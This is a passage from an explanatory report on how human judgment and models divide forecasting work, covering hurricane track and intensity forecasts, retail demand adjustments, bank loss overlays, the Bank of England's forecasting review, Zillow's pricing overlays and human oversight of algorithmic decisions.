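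| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: DeepMind | Pacific: official | Pacific: HCCA | Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 87.3 |

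In the Atlantic, the official three-day forecasts beat 11 of the 12 models and blends in the comparison. The exception was DeepMind's model, whose average error was 18% smaller than the forecasters'. It was barely better than the forecasters at four days and slightly worse at five. In the Pacific, it matched the forecasters at one day but was 27% better at four.

Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic advantage slight. They measure skill as the percentage improvement on a baseline that knows only the storm's recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms:

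skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For forecasts made three days ahead, the baseline had an average error of 293.5 miles, which gives the official forecasts a skill of 72.3% and DeepMind's model 77.3%. The gap is only five percentage points, but it means the official forecasts missed by an extra 15 miles on average.

The forecasters could consult DeepMind's forecasts, and copying them would usually have improved the predicted track. But this is clear only in hindsight, because in 2025 the forecasters had no earlier season of live use by which to judge the model. When the best of a dozen models is picked after the season, it will also have done well partly by luck. Some AI forecasts did not arrive on time. The samples are also small, and the five-day Atlantic figures rest on 59 forecasts, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm.

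The official forecasts' lead over HCCA in 2025 is not clear evidence of human insight either, because part of it may have come from DeepMind's model. Forecasters could see that model's output in 2025, but according to Brown, the center added the model to some of its automatic blends only in 2026.

### Storms that strengthen suddenly

People did better at predicting wind speed. In the Atlantic, the average errors of the official forecasts and DeepMind's model were within 1.5 knots of each other at every lead time. In the Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate at every lead time, with an average error at three days of 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind's model.

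The best evidence for human value concerns rapid intensification, an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) within 24 hours. Such cases made up about a tenth of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025. A forecaster who never predicted one would therefore be right about 90% of the time and be useless, so the center uses a measure that ignores correct forecasts of nothing happening:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

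If 20 episodes occur and a forecaster predicts 12, of which nine happen, there are nine hits, 11 misses and three false alarms. The index is 9/23, or 39%.

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official forecasts caught more episodes and had a higher index in 2025 than any model available in real time. The same was true of 2023 to 2025 together.

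Part of this advantage may come from how the comparison treats DeepMind's model. In 2025 the model produced 50 scenarios for each storm, and the verification used their mean. Suppose the wind increases by 40 knots in 40% of the scenarios and by 10 knots in the rest. The mean increase is 22 knots, which does not count as rapid intensification, even though the model gave rapid intensification a 40% chance. A forecaster who looks at the scenarios separately can choose to predict the large increase, which is a good use of the model's output but requires no information the model lacks.

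When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, forecasters had used DeepMind's model and improved on its intensity forecasts. Almost three days before landfall, when Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, they predicted that it would reach land as a Category 5. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes this largely to the model's clear projections. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than those of every model up to four days ahead. DeepMind's model predicted the track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better.

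### The 2026 season

The objection about hindsight is weaker for 2026, because DeepMind's model already had a record of accurate forecasts when the season began. By 6 September its track forecasts were again more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. These figures are from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model and the forecasters were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

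The figures are provisional. Franklin and several of the center's staff are also co-authors of DeepMind's paper on the model, but track errors are distances that others can recalculate. Most of the evidence probably comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms all season, and only one became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

DeepMind's model predicted that that hurricane, Isaias, would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in October. Conventional models first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. The forecasters had kept close to DeepMind's forecast from their first advisory. They used judgement in choosing which model to follow, but following a model doesn't make it more accurate, and forecasters who always follow DeepMind's will get less practice at noticing its mistakes.

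Analysts may also find the models' mistakes harder to understand. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists uncomfortable. They have a practical reason to be, because if they see dry air approaching a storm and cannot tell how much the model has already allowed for it, they may count the same evidence twice.

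Some model faults are obvious enough that people learn to allow for them, and this knowledge is useful until developers correct the fault. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but badly underestimated storm strength, so an experienced forecaster knew to disregard its wind speeds. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction for the single-run version of the model. On data from 2025, the correction cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size.

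### Is the official forecast still the best?

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett calls the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast." This is true of Atlantic track forecasts for 2023 to 2025 combined, where the best individual model had about 5% less skill than the official forecasts, but DeepMind's model was too new to be included in that comparison. For tracks in 2025 alone, Hogsett's claim is wrong at most lead times, and it doesn't match the figures for 2026 up to September either.

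The claim about consistency has better support. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than the leading models and blends did, though that comparison also leaves out DeepMind. Forecasters aim for consistency because a mayor who orders an evacuation and cancels it six hours later will have trouble ordering another. If a model's landfall point moves 60 miles east, forecasters might move theirs by 30 and wait for the next run. This makes their forecast less accurate if the shift is real, but more accurate if it is noise. Part of DeepMind's lead may therefore exist because forecasters aim for consistency as well as accuracy, much as a judge may consider something other than misconduct.

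Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, illustrates the trade-off. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted from run to run. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. But steadiness doesn't require anyone to notice anything, because a formula could produce it by averaging successive runs.

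These comparisons don't show whether the forecasters have information about a storm's track that DeepMind's model lacks. A less accurate forecaster can still have useful information, as Alur and colleagues' invented expert did. Researchers could use the center's archive to check whether, when the official forecast differed from DeepMind's, the storm tended to end up on the same side of DeepMind's forecast as the official one. If it did, a blend of the two could be more accurate than either alone, even though the official forecast has the larger average error.

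### Ordinary weather

Automated forecasts of everyday temperatures and rain caught up with people much earlier. In 2005, Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass published a comparison covering 29 places in the United States for a year from August 2003. A plain average of forecasts from three physics models, each with a statistical correction, matched or beat the National Weather Service's forecasters at nearly every location. The comparison is one of several that Stuart and colleagues cite as evidence that automated accuracy may surpass human skill.

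Compared with the automated forecasts, the forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal. Both results fit the idea that people help most when they have outside information. On the first day, a forecaster can use observations that arrived after the model started, but those observations matter less by the third day. Extreme temperatures are rare, so a statistical correction has few past cases to learn from.

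American forecasters now usually edit an automated forecast instead of writing their own. They choose a model or a blend of models to fill a digital map, then change the values they disagree with. In 2022 Stuart and colleagues expected that better models would probably confine this editing to high-impact events. The results for rapid intensification suggest that editing is most likely to be worth the effort for those events.

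### When the system can read

The weather models in these comparisons take numbers, but a planner usually hears about a promotion or a road closure in words. A language model can use those words to adjust a numerical forecast. The simplest method is to give it the recent sales figures and the text, and ask for the next figures. It can also be given a statistical forecast and supply only the adjustment. Or it can turn the text into an input, such as "road closed, Friday, eight hours", for an ordinary forecasting model. For current events, the system first searches the news and discards anything irrelevant to the question.

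In the earlier bakery example, the bakery's model predicts sales of 300 loaves on the Friday of the road closure. Suppose a council notice lists the road as closed to cars from 7:00 to 15:00. To estimate the effect, the language model needs the share of sales made in those hours and the share of customers who drive. If 70% of sales fall in those hours, 40% of customers drive, and all the drivers stay away, the bakery loses 300 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 84 sales, and the forecast falls to 216. The notice contains neither share. The first could come from the bakery's till records, but the second may have to come from the language model's information about other shops, which could be wrong for this one.

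Still, this is progress on events with no precedent in the records, where simpler formulas fail. A language model can draw on descriptions of road closures elsewhere, and its training text contains plenty about broken legs like the one that kept Meehl's professor at home. But someone has to write down that the particular road has closed or the leg is broken, and give the system access to that information.

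*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use written information in forecasting. Its benchmark has 71 tasks in which the past numbers alone are not enough. In one task, a text warns that a heat wave will multiply electricity use for a few hours. A large language model given the numbers and the text in a simple prompt had the best results, ahead of statistical methods that could not read the text, but the language models tested also made occasional very large errors. The heat-wave task gives the size of the effect, so a model only has to apply it at the right time. A newspaper would report the heat wave without that figure, and the reader would have to work out the effect on electricity demand.

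Tests on past events can overstate a language model's forecasting skill, because its training text may include the outcome. Forecasting contests avoid this by asking about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, while a 0.26-point lead means about a quarter of one percent more.

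In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported the following month in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won it before.

People and models can read the same news in such contests, so the results mainly measure how well they interpret public information. Analysts who think they read the news more carefully than a model now have little evidence for it. Byun and Wilder compared people with 2025 language models on a similar set of questions and found their errors so alike that combining the forecasts brought almost no improvement. Combining can help two equally accurate teams when they are right about different questions. The contests don't test a planner's knowledge of one company's customers, because their questions are about events that the public can follow.

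### What still does not reach the system

Many useful facts never become text or numbers. A caseworker may notice that there is no food in the kitchen and not write it down. This is mostly a data collection problem. An organisation can record hotline calls and transcribe them with software, and a system can prompt a shop manager each Monday to report anything unusual coming up. But nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, and recording them all takes a lot of time. If a fact matters in one case in 1,000 and takes a minute to record, each useful record takes almost 17 hours of work. An analyst who writes down only what seems odd spends much less time on each useful record.

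A formula can use hunches that people cannot explain. A clinician can rate an uneasy feeling about a patient from 1 to 10, and the formula can weight that number like any other judgement, though someone must still meet the patient to give the rating.

The usual obstacle to giving a model confidential knowledge is a rule. A sales director may know that the company is about to lose its largest customer but be forbidden to tell the planning department. The directors could allow the company's forecasting system to receive this fact, but the forecast might then reveal it, because planners who saw expected orders fall by a third would guess the reason. Collecting information can also discourage people from sharing it. A neighbour who confides in a hotline worker may say much less if software stores and scores every word, and more storage or a better model would not solve that problem.

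Direct observation depends mostly on instruments and time. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists inputs to DeepMind's cyclone model that include temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at two successive times, on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. The model predicts the storm's maximum wind but does not receive the measured value as an input. Separate software uses observed storm data when it begins to track the storm. If an aircraft finds that the eye has just contracted, the model cannot use that finding directly, although aircraft measurements can influence the estimate of the atmosphere from which it starts.

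Developers could add such inputs, though leaving them out may reduce accuracy less than a forecaster would expect. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the model predicts intensity so well from such coarse data. The delay in getting data is harder to overcome. The model computes a 15-day forecast in about a minute, but other software must first assemble the world's observations, and Alet and colleagues allow six hours for this in their tests. During that time, a forecaster watching live satellite images has newer information than the model.

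People can also decide where to collect more observations. In September 2025, Hurricane Humberto and the developing storm Imelda were close enough that they might affect each other's paths, and the models predicted different paths for Imelda. Instead of guessing at an adjustment, the center's forecasters gathered more data for the models by having an aircraft fly around both storms on the same flight, which the center had never done before. Software could learn to choose flight paths as well, so this division of labour may change too.

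An organisation's own plans are often the easiest information to supply. If the marketing department keeps its promotions in a calendar, someone can connect it to the forecasting system so that planners no longer need to remember the dates. But the system cannot receive a plan that does not exist yet. A retailer may decide on a half-price promotion only after seeing a forecast of weak sales. That forecast cannot take the decision as given, because the decision depends on the forecast. No added data source can remove this dependence, but the system can work around it by making two forecasts, say 500 tins of soup without the promotion and 900 with it. The manager who then approves the promotion is determining which forecast applies, rather than noticing something the model missed.

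## How do organisations divide the work between analysts and models?

An organisation that has both a model and analysts must decide which cases the analysts review, whether they see the model's prediction before forming a view, and what they may change. Research offers limited help with these choices. Fildes and colleagues listed organisational design among the topics missing from the special issue of 21 articles on judgment in forecasting that they introduced.

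### Every case or only some?

Analysts who review every prediction have the best chance of catching an outside influence, but the work is slow. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that adjustments in case studies often took many working hours and brought only a small net improvement.

People who open a forecast also tend to change it. *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) describes an online experiment in which some participants received sales forecasts that already accounted for an upcoming promotion. These participants were told that the forecasts were optimal, but they still changed 83% to 90% of them.

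Companies can therefore reserve review for the forecasts that matter most. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) recommends more human review for strategic forecasts, such as those for data-centre capacity, which Google plans years ahead. Analysts have less time to adjust routine forecasts, and adjusting them helps less. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) reports that the food company Kraft Heinz tracks the share of computer forecasts that nobody has changed. Van Hove, who works for a software vendor, wants that share to grow. However, planners can meet such a target by leaving a forecast unchanged even when they know about something the model cannot see, such as a road closure.

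People who intervene rarely can still pick the wrong cases. In the study of 30 million forecasts at a European grocery retailer, planners changed only about 5%, and half of their changes helped, according to the German science news service idw. Some planners corrected for weather or discounts that the AI system had already taken into account.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many organisations let the model's uncertainty decide who handles a case. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970. If a reviewer always gets the answer right, a case is worth referring when

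model's chance of error > cost of a review / cost of a mistake.

If a review costs £3 and a mistake costs £20, a case is worth reviewing when the model's prediction has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. A loan applicant with a 60% chance of repaying therefore goes to a loan officer, because predicting repayment would be wrong 40% of the time. An applicant with a 95% chance of repaying doesn't need a review, because the same prediction would be wrong only 5% of the time.

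For Meehl's professor, the formula gives a 90% chance that he will go to the movies. Its estimated chance of error is therefore 10%, so under this rule nobody reviews the case. His broken leg does not change the estimate, because the formula calculates its prediction and its confidence from the same inputs, which do not include the leg.

Referring uncertain cases to people also gives them many cases where they cannot improve on the model's prediction. A prediction about a loan applicant may be uncertain because the records are thin, and a phone call could then help. It may also be uncertain because repayment really is about as likely as default, and then the loan officer will do no better than the model.

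Methods known as learning to defer deal with this second problem by estimating the person's errors as well as the model's. David Madras and colleagues proposed one in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag another in 2020. They train a predictor together with a rule for handing cases over, using past cases that include the person's decisions. The ideal rule refers a case with recorded inputs *x* when

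*P*(model wrong | *x*) > *P*(person wrong | *x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the person's time, expressed on the same scale as errors. Suppose a review costs as much as five percentage points of error. If the model is wrong about 30% of new car parts and a merchant about 20%, the merchant should decide. If the figures for established parts are 10% and 12%, the model should.

Such a rule can learn where people tend to have outside information, but it cannot recognise a single broken leg, because it chooses using only *x*. Suppose the professor has a broken leg on one Friday in 500, and a reviewer follows the formula except on that Friday. The formula is wrong on about 10.2% of Fridays and the reviewer on 10.0%. That difference is too small to justify any realistic cost of reviewing, so the best rule leaves every Friday to the formula, including the one with the broken leg.

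Deferral rules also require records of people's decisions and the outcomes for every type of case, but some of those outcomes are often missing because of selective labels. A person who starts receiving only difficult cases may also have a different error rate than they had on the earlier mix.

Information about the broken leg therefore has to come from outside the model, as it did from the professor's doctor. An organisation can let a shop manager or nurse open any case, however confident the model is. It can also have people check a small random sample of the confident predictions to estimate how many exceptions the routing rule misses.

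### Who goes first?

An analyst who sees the model's prediction first can start from it and add only what the model left out. But if the prediction looks reasonable, the analyst may stop thinking. Asking for the analyst's own estimate first keeps the prediction from influencing it, but this takes longer, and the analyst may then want to defend that estimate.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom recorded provisional findings before they saw an AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording their findings first thus made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, though 19 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

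For sales forecasts, the psychologist Nigel Harvey recommends starting from the model's forecast. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, he summarises research showing that adjusting a statistical forecast works better than making one's own forecast and revising it in light of the statistical one. If an organisation already has two separate forecasts, he advises averaging them mechanically.

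Whether analysts should make their judgements before or after seeing the model's output may depend on what the organisation wants to learn. To test whether its analysts have information the model lacks, it needs some judgements made without the model's influence. It could hide the output in, say, one case out of 20 and show it in the rest. Another compromise is to ask analysts for relevant facts before showing them the prediction. A planner who has written "road closed Friday" is less likely to forget the closure when shown a plausible forecast of 300 loaves.

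### Changing the output, an input or the model

Most of the planners in the company studies changed the output by typing a new figure over the forecast. This is quick and works for an event that has never happened before, but the planner has to guess the size of the effect. The merchants in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* changed an input instead. This keeps an opinion about sales separate from the decision about stock, but an inaccurate input still leads to a poor order.

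*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes a method that keeps planners' involvement to a minimum. In two case studies covering more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a downward change, but bad at judging the size of upward changes. The method uses those strengths and avoids the weakness. Its accuracy was similar to that of more traditional methods, but in an online experiment it cut the time spent on planning by 38% compared with traditional judgmental forecasting.

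Planners can also change the model itself. At a large British retailer of household goods, they could mark weeks with events such as "Back to college", and the software estimated the effect of each event from past sales. One mark can apply to thousands of products. This approach is close to Human-Guided Learning.

Sroginis found that the planners overused event marks. Of 197,007 product-shop combinations, 92% had at least one marked event, and some had as many as 31 event variables for 111 weeks of sales. Almost half of the marks were on products with three weeks of sales or fewer, too few for any model to estimate an effect.

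The company had not saved its software's original forecasts, so Sroginis could not measure directly what the planners had added. Instead, the thesis compares the company's final forecasts with versions of exponential smoothing. The table gives each error as a multiple of a product's average weekly sales, and lower values are better.

| What planners had done | Company's final forecast | Smoothing with promotions | The same plus all event variables | Only variables with a significant effect |
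|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked an event | 121.8 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| Adjusted one shop's forecast during a promotion | 13.8 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Adjusted a product in all shops | 89.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Marked an event and adjusted the forecast as well | 267.1 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 60.0 |

The errors are so large partly because most products sold nothing in most weeks, and partly because the measure squares errors, so a few very large errors count heavily. One adjustment to all shops raised a forecast by more than 42,000%. The first column also reflects the quality of the company's own model as well as the planners' work, so it cannot show how much harm the planners did.

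The other three columns are easier to compare because they all use the same smoothing method. Adding the planners' events did not change the error in the weeks the planners had marked, but keeping only the significant variables reduced the error by about a tenth. That reduction is probably overstated, because Sroginis chose the variables using all 111 weeks, including the test weeks.

On average, 11% of the event variables were significant at the 5% level. About 5% would be significant even if none had any effect, so perhaps half of the significant ones reflected real effects. Sroginis also takes it as a good sign that nearly every event was significant for some product, but with so many products this would happen by chance.

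The planners did best when they worked on a single shop's promotion, where they almost always lowered the forecast. They did worst when they marked an event and then also adjusted the forecast. They may have counted the same event twice, although many of these weeks were around Christmas and hard to forecast anyway. Sroginis suggests asking planners whether they expect the influence to recur, and having them add a variable if they do and adjust the forecast if they don't.

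### Banks and the loans that have not failed yet

Banks make this choice under the eyes of auditors and supervisors. International accounting rules known as IFRS 9, in force since 2018, require a bank to set money aside for losses it expects on its loans. In simplified form, its models calculate

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed.

Suppose restaurants owe a bank £100 million, each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank would lose 40% of any debt that defaulted. The expected loss is £0.8 million. If the bank then learns that a long closure will raise the chance of default to 4% for half of this debt, the average chance becomes 3% and the expected loss rises to £1.2 million. The extra £0.4 million is an overlay, also called a post-model adjustment.

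During the pandemic, many such influences fell outside the models' scope at once. Output collapsed. In earlier recessions this had led to waves of defaults, but now governments were paying wages and guaranteeing loans. Banks also let customers postpone payments, so a borrower in serious trouble might show no arrears. A model that relied on output could therefore predict far too many defaults, and one that relied on arrears could predict too few. In March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board advised banks to consider overlays wherever their models could not reflect the effects of Covid-19, and many did so.

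When defaults stayed low in 2021, banks released much of the money they had set aside. The overlays may still have been reasonable when banks made them, because continued government support was one reason for the low defaults. They are hard to score because a bank would have to separate the error that came from the economy from the error that came from its judgment about borrowers.

The effect of an overlay also depends on where it enters the calculation. Under IFRS 9, a bank sets aside one year's expected losses for a healthy loan, but expected losses over the loan's whole life once its risk has risen significantly. If managers add £0.4 million to the total, the struggling restaurants' loans stay in the healthy group. If they instead raise the restaurants' probability of default, some of the loans may move to the other group, which would raise the total further. In a 2024 report on overlays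 for new kinds of risk, the European Central Bank's supervisors favoured adjustments tied to the affected borrowers over broad additions to the total.

Supervisors also try to stop overlays from becoming permanent. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued guidance in 2015 that treats overlays as temporary. Under this guidance, a bank should update its method if the reason for an overlay is likely to last. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. The principles require procedures for independent review of post-model adjustments.

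Independent review is useful partly because overlays affect profit. Managers who set an overlay too high in a good year can release the excess in a bad one, which makes the bank's results look steadier. The accounting rules require an unbiased estimate, and an overlay used as a cushion is biased in the same way as a sales forecast that includes safety stock.

### Judgment at the Bank of England

A central bank's forecasters face a harder version of the same task, because they have only a few forecasts a year to learn from. The Bank of England publishes forecasts of inflation and growth every quarter, and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, is responsible for them. The staff start with models, mainly one called COMPASS, which the Bank introduced in 2011. They then add information from other models, surveys and their own judgment. The committee discusses the result and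 can ask for changes.

Some of that information comes from the Bank's regional agents, who ask companies about the pay rises they plan. Suppose the model predicts wage growth of 3%, but the companies plan rises of 5%. The staff can impose the higher path on the model, and software calculates which unexplained shocks would produce it. The model then calculates how the higher wages would affect prices and spending, so the forecast stays consistent. If forecasters need a shock in the same direction quarter after quarter, the model probably leaves out a lasting influence.

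After inflation rose far above the Bank's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened, but that other central banks and forecasters had similar problems. Energy prices and other shocks explained much of the error. He was more critical of the tools, finding that some software was out of date, that COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and that years of makeshift fixes had left a complicated system that limited what the staff could analyse.

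Judgment thus helped the staff work around a weak model, but workarounds accumulate if nobody repairs the model. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank modernise its software, keep improving its models and publish alternative scenarios. He also asked staff to report significant forecast errors and their sources to the committee, particularly errors not caused by surprises in the assumptions. If gas prices unexpectedly double, for example, the committee can learn little from a poor inflation forecast about how well the staff judged wages.

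The Bank accepted the recommendations and began changes that it expected to take years. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, the minutes have also set out each committee member's reasoning separately. Readers can now compare several views of the economy, but with four forecasts a year, any improvement in accuracy would take years to show.

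Some evidence supports the use of judgment in central-bank forecasting. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, found that judgmental forecasts of American inflation, including those of the Federal Reserve's staff, were very hard for statistical models to beat. Much of the advantage came from a good estimate of current inflation and a sensible view of where it would settle. A good estimate of current inflation often depends on news not yet in the quarterly statistics.

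### What Zillow's analysts could change

Zillow, the property website, bought and resold houses from 2018 to 2021. It had to predict what each house would sell for some months later, after light repairs. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company at first hired local estate agents to propose a price, which it compared with the algorithm's. Another team in Seattle then checked the offer.

Shareholders who later sued Zillow alleged that a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and that the company's models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). On this account, the expert corrected an input to the models, and could allow for a new kitchen without having to forecast the market.

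Zillow reduced these checks to make offers faster and more cheaply. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert. Months before the business closed, Stanford researchers warned that the need for speed might keep such companies from evaluating homes carefully (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*).

That spring, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had predicted. Zillow's offers were too low and it missed its buying targets, so it had good reason to correct the models. But the shareholders allege that from about June to August, managers raised offers in all markets by an average of 4% to 8% above the price that the algorithm and the analysts had set. A 2024 ruling, which Zillow Group (2026) included in a petition to the US Supreme Court, puts the alleged increases at up to 7%. The rulings reproduced in the petition allowed shareholders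 to sue as a group but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

These increases were also called overlays, but they differed from those of a well-run bank. They did not depend on the particular house, and their purpose was to buy more houses. They may also have counted the same market trends twice, because on 15 June 2021 Zillow announced a new version of the Zestimate that reacted faster to those trends. If the new version corrected even part of the lag, a general increase on top was too large.

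Zillow bought almost 10,000 houses in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second. An employee quoted in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) recalled that 74% of homeowners who asked for an offer ended up selling, although executives had wanted 50% to 60%. The acceptance rate was valuable information from outside the model, because owners know their houses and accept most readily when a company has overvalued them. It could have served as a warning months before the resale prices came in.

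In November, Zillow closed the business and wrote down the value of its houses by up to $569 million, or about $30,000 each. The houses it planned to sell to investors were worth about $400,000 on average. At that price, an overlay of 4% to 8% is $16,000 to $32,000, so the alleged overlays were large enough to account for much of the loss. Zillow may also have lost money because it lacked the workers to renovate so many houses. The median time it held a house rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October, and it paid interest and taxes during that time.

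Zillow blamed its inability to predict prices accurately enough, while Bloomberg Businessweek's sources blamed the way it had used its software. Both can be right, since a company needs its local experts most when its forecasts are unreliable, and Zillow was using them less. But nobody outside the company has published the algorithm's original price, the expert's adjustment and the overlay for each house. With those figures and the resale price, one could calculate how much each step gained or lost.

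### From a council notice to the model

The bakery example shows what a sound process would record. On Monday, the planner reads that the road outside one shop will be closed on Friday. She first checks whether the model has a variable for closures, and it does not. The forecast is 300 loaves. She expects the closure to reduce sales by 84, as calculated earlier, so she proposes 216.

Before Friday, she enters the model's forecast, her own figure, the reason, the source and the dates of the closure. The software must save the original forecast of 300, which the British retailer's software did not do. A short list of reasons to choose from, such as "road closure" or "promotion", lets the company group similar cases later and avoids the erratic notes that planners kept at the British companies. She can add a free note for anything unusual.

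A form that separates kinds of evidence may also help analysts recognise worthless notes. In Sroginis's experiment with 188 participants, some saw all their notes about a product in one block of text, while others saw them under headings such as "Promotions" and "Marketing Research". When the forecast left out the promotion, participants who saw the headings marked 34% of the worthless notes as useful, while the others marked 56%. However, those who saw the headings also made smaller adjustments when large ones were needed, so the headings may have made them more cautious in general.

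Next, a colleague approves or rejects the change. For 84 loaves this should take a minute, and the company might require approval only above a certain size. The colleague checks that the closure is real, that the model does not already include it, and that 216 is what the planner expects to sell, since the planner may have included safety stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested whether people confuse expected sales with the stock needed to avoid running out. In a sample of 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, a high target for keeping products in stock inflated forecasts, especially during promotions. If the colleague rejects the change, the software should still record the planner's figure so that the company can score the rejection too.

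On Friday the shop sells 240 loaves. The model's forecast was 60 too high and the planner's 24 too low, so her adjustment reduced the error by 36 loaves. That is its forecast value added. A company can calculate the same measure for every step of its process:

| Step | Average error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's sales | 20% | – |
| Model | 15% | +5 points |
| Planner's adjustment | 14% | +1 point |
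| Monthly review meeting | 16% | −2 points |

In this invented company, the meeting undoes the planner's work, so cancelling it would free half a dozen managers for an afternoon. If the company had compared only the first and last rows, it would have concluded that its process worked.

One Friday is weak evidence about closures. If the model's error on ordinary Fridays is typically 15 loaves, the true effect of this closure could easily be 45 or 75 instead of 60. After five similar closures, the typical error of the average falls to about 7 loaves, and the company can also see whether its planners exaggerate. Harvey recommends keeping records for this purpose, and van Hove suggests reporting the bias back to planners by reason and type of product.

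If closures recur and their effect is reasonably steady, the company adds a variable for them, and the planner only has to enter the dates. If a reason repeatedly fails to improve forecasts, the company drops it. Software can also retire individual adjustments. StockIQ's *Model Adjustments* describes a system that does this for longer-lasting changes to a model. After a waiting period, the system compares the adjusted model's error with that of the current unadjusted model. It retires the adjustment once the unadjusted model is more accurate, or after about six months for monthly forecasts and 13 weeks for weekly ones.

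The planner needs to know when the model starts using the new variable. If the model has already lowered Friday's forecast to 240 and she subtracts another 84 out of habit, the shop will bake 156 loaves and run out before lunch.

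## What makes human oversight of predictions effective?

A bakery that records its planner's adjustments does so only to improve its forecasts. When a prediction helps decide whether someone gets a loan, a job or bail, people also expect a human reviewer to protect that person from a wrong or unfair decision, and to answer for the decision afterwards. All three purposes are called human oversight, but an arrangement may serve one without serving another.

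Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 loan applicants a month, and a loan officer may reverse refusals but not approvals. The officer reverses 20 of them. Eight of those applicants repay and 12 default, so the bank ends up with four fewer correct predictions overall. The officer has still protected eight people from an undeserved refusal, though the other 12 do not benefit from loans they cannot repay. If the officer instead has to sign every refusal and cannot reverse any, the bank can name the officer when an applicant complains, but the applicants are no better protected.

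After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, Green (2021) recounts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The human reviewers had not corrected the match, but their involvement allowed those who had chosen the system to blame them.

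People subject to AI decisions care about more than accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between profiles that differed in how an employer used AI. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a profile if a human decided after AI made suggestions than if AI decided alone. They also valued a right to appeal, about as much when the system made few errors as when it made many. The experiment could not establish the same for human involvement, which people may want partly as protection against mistakes.

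### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

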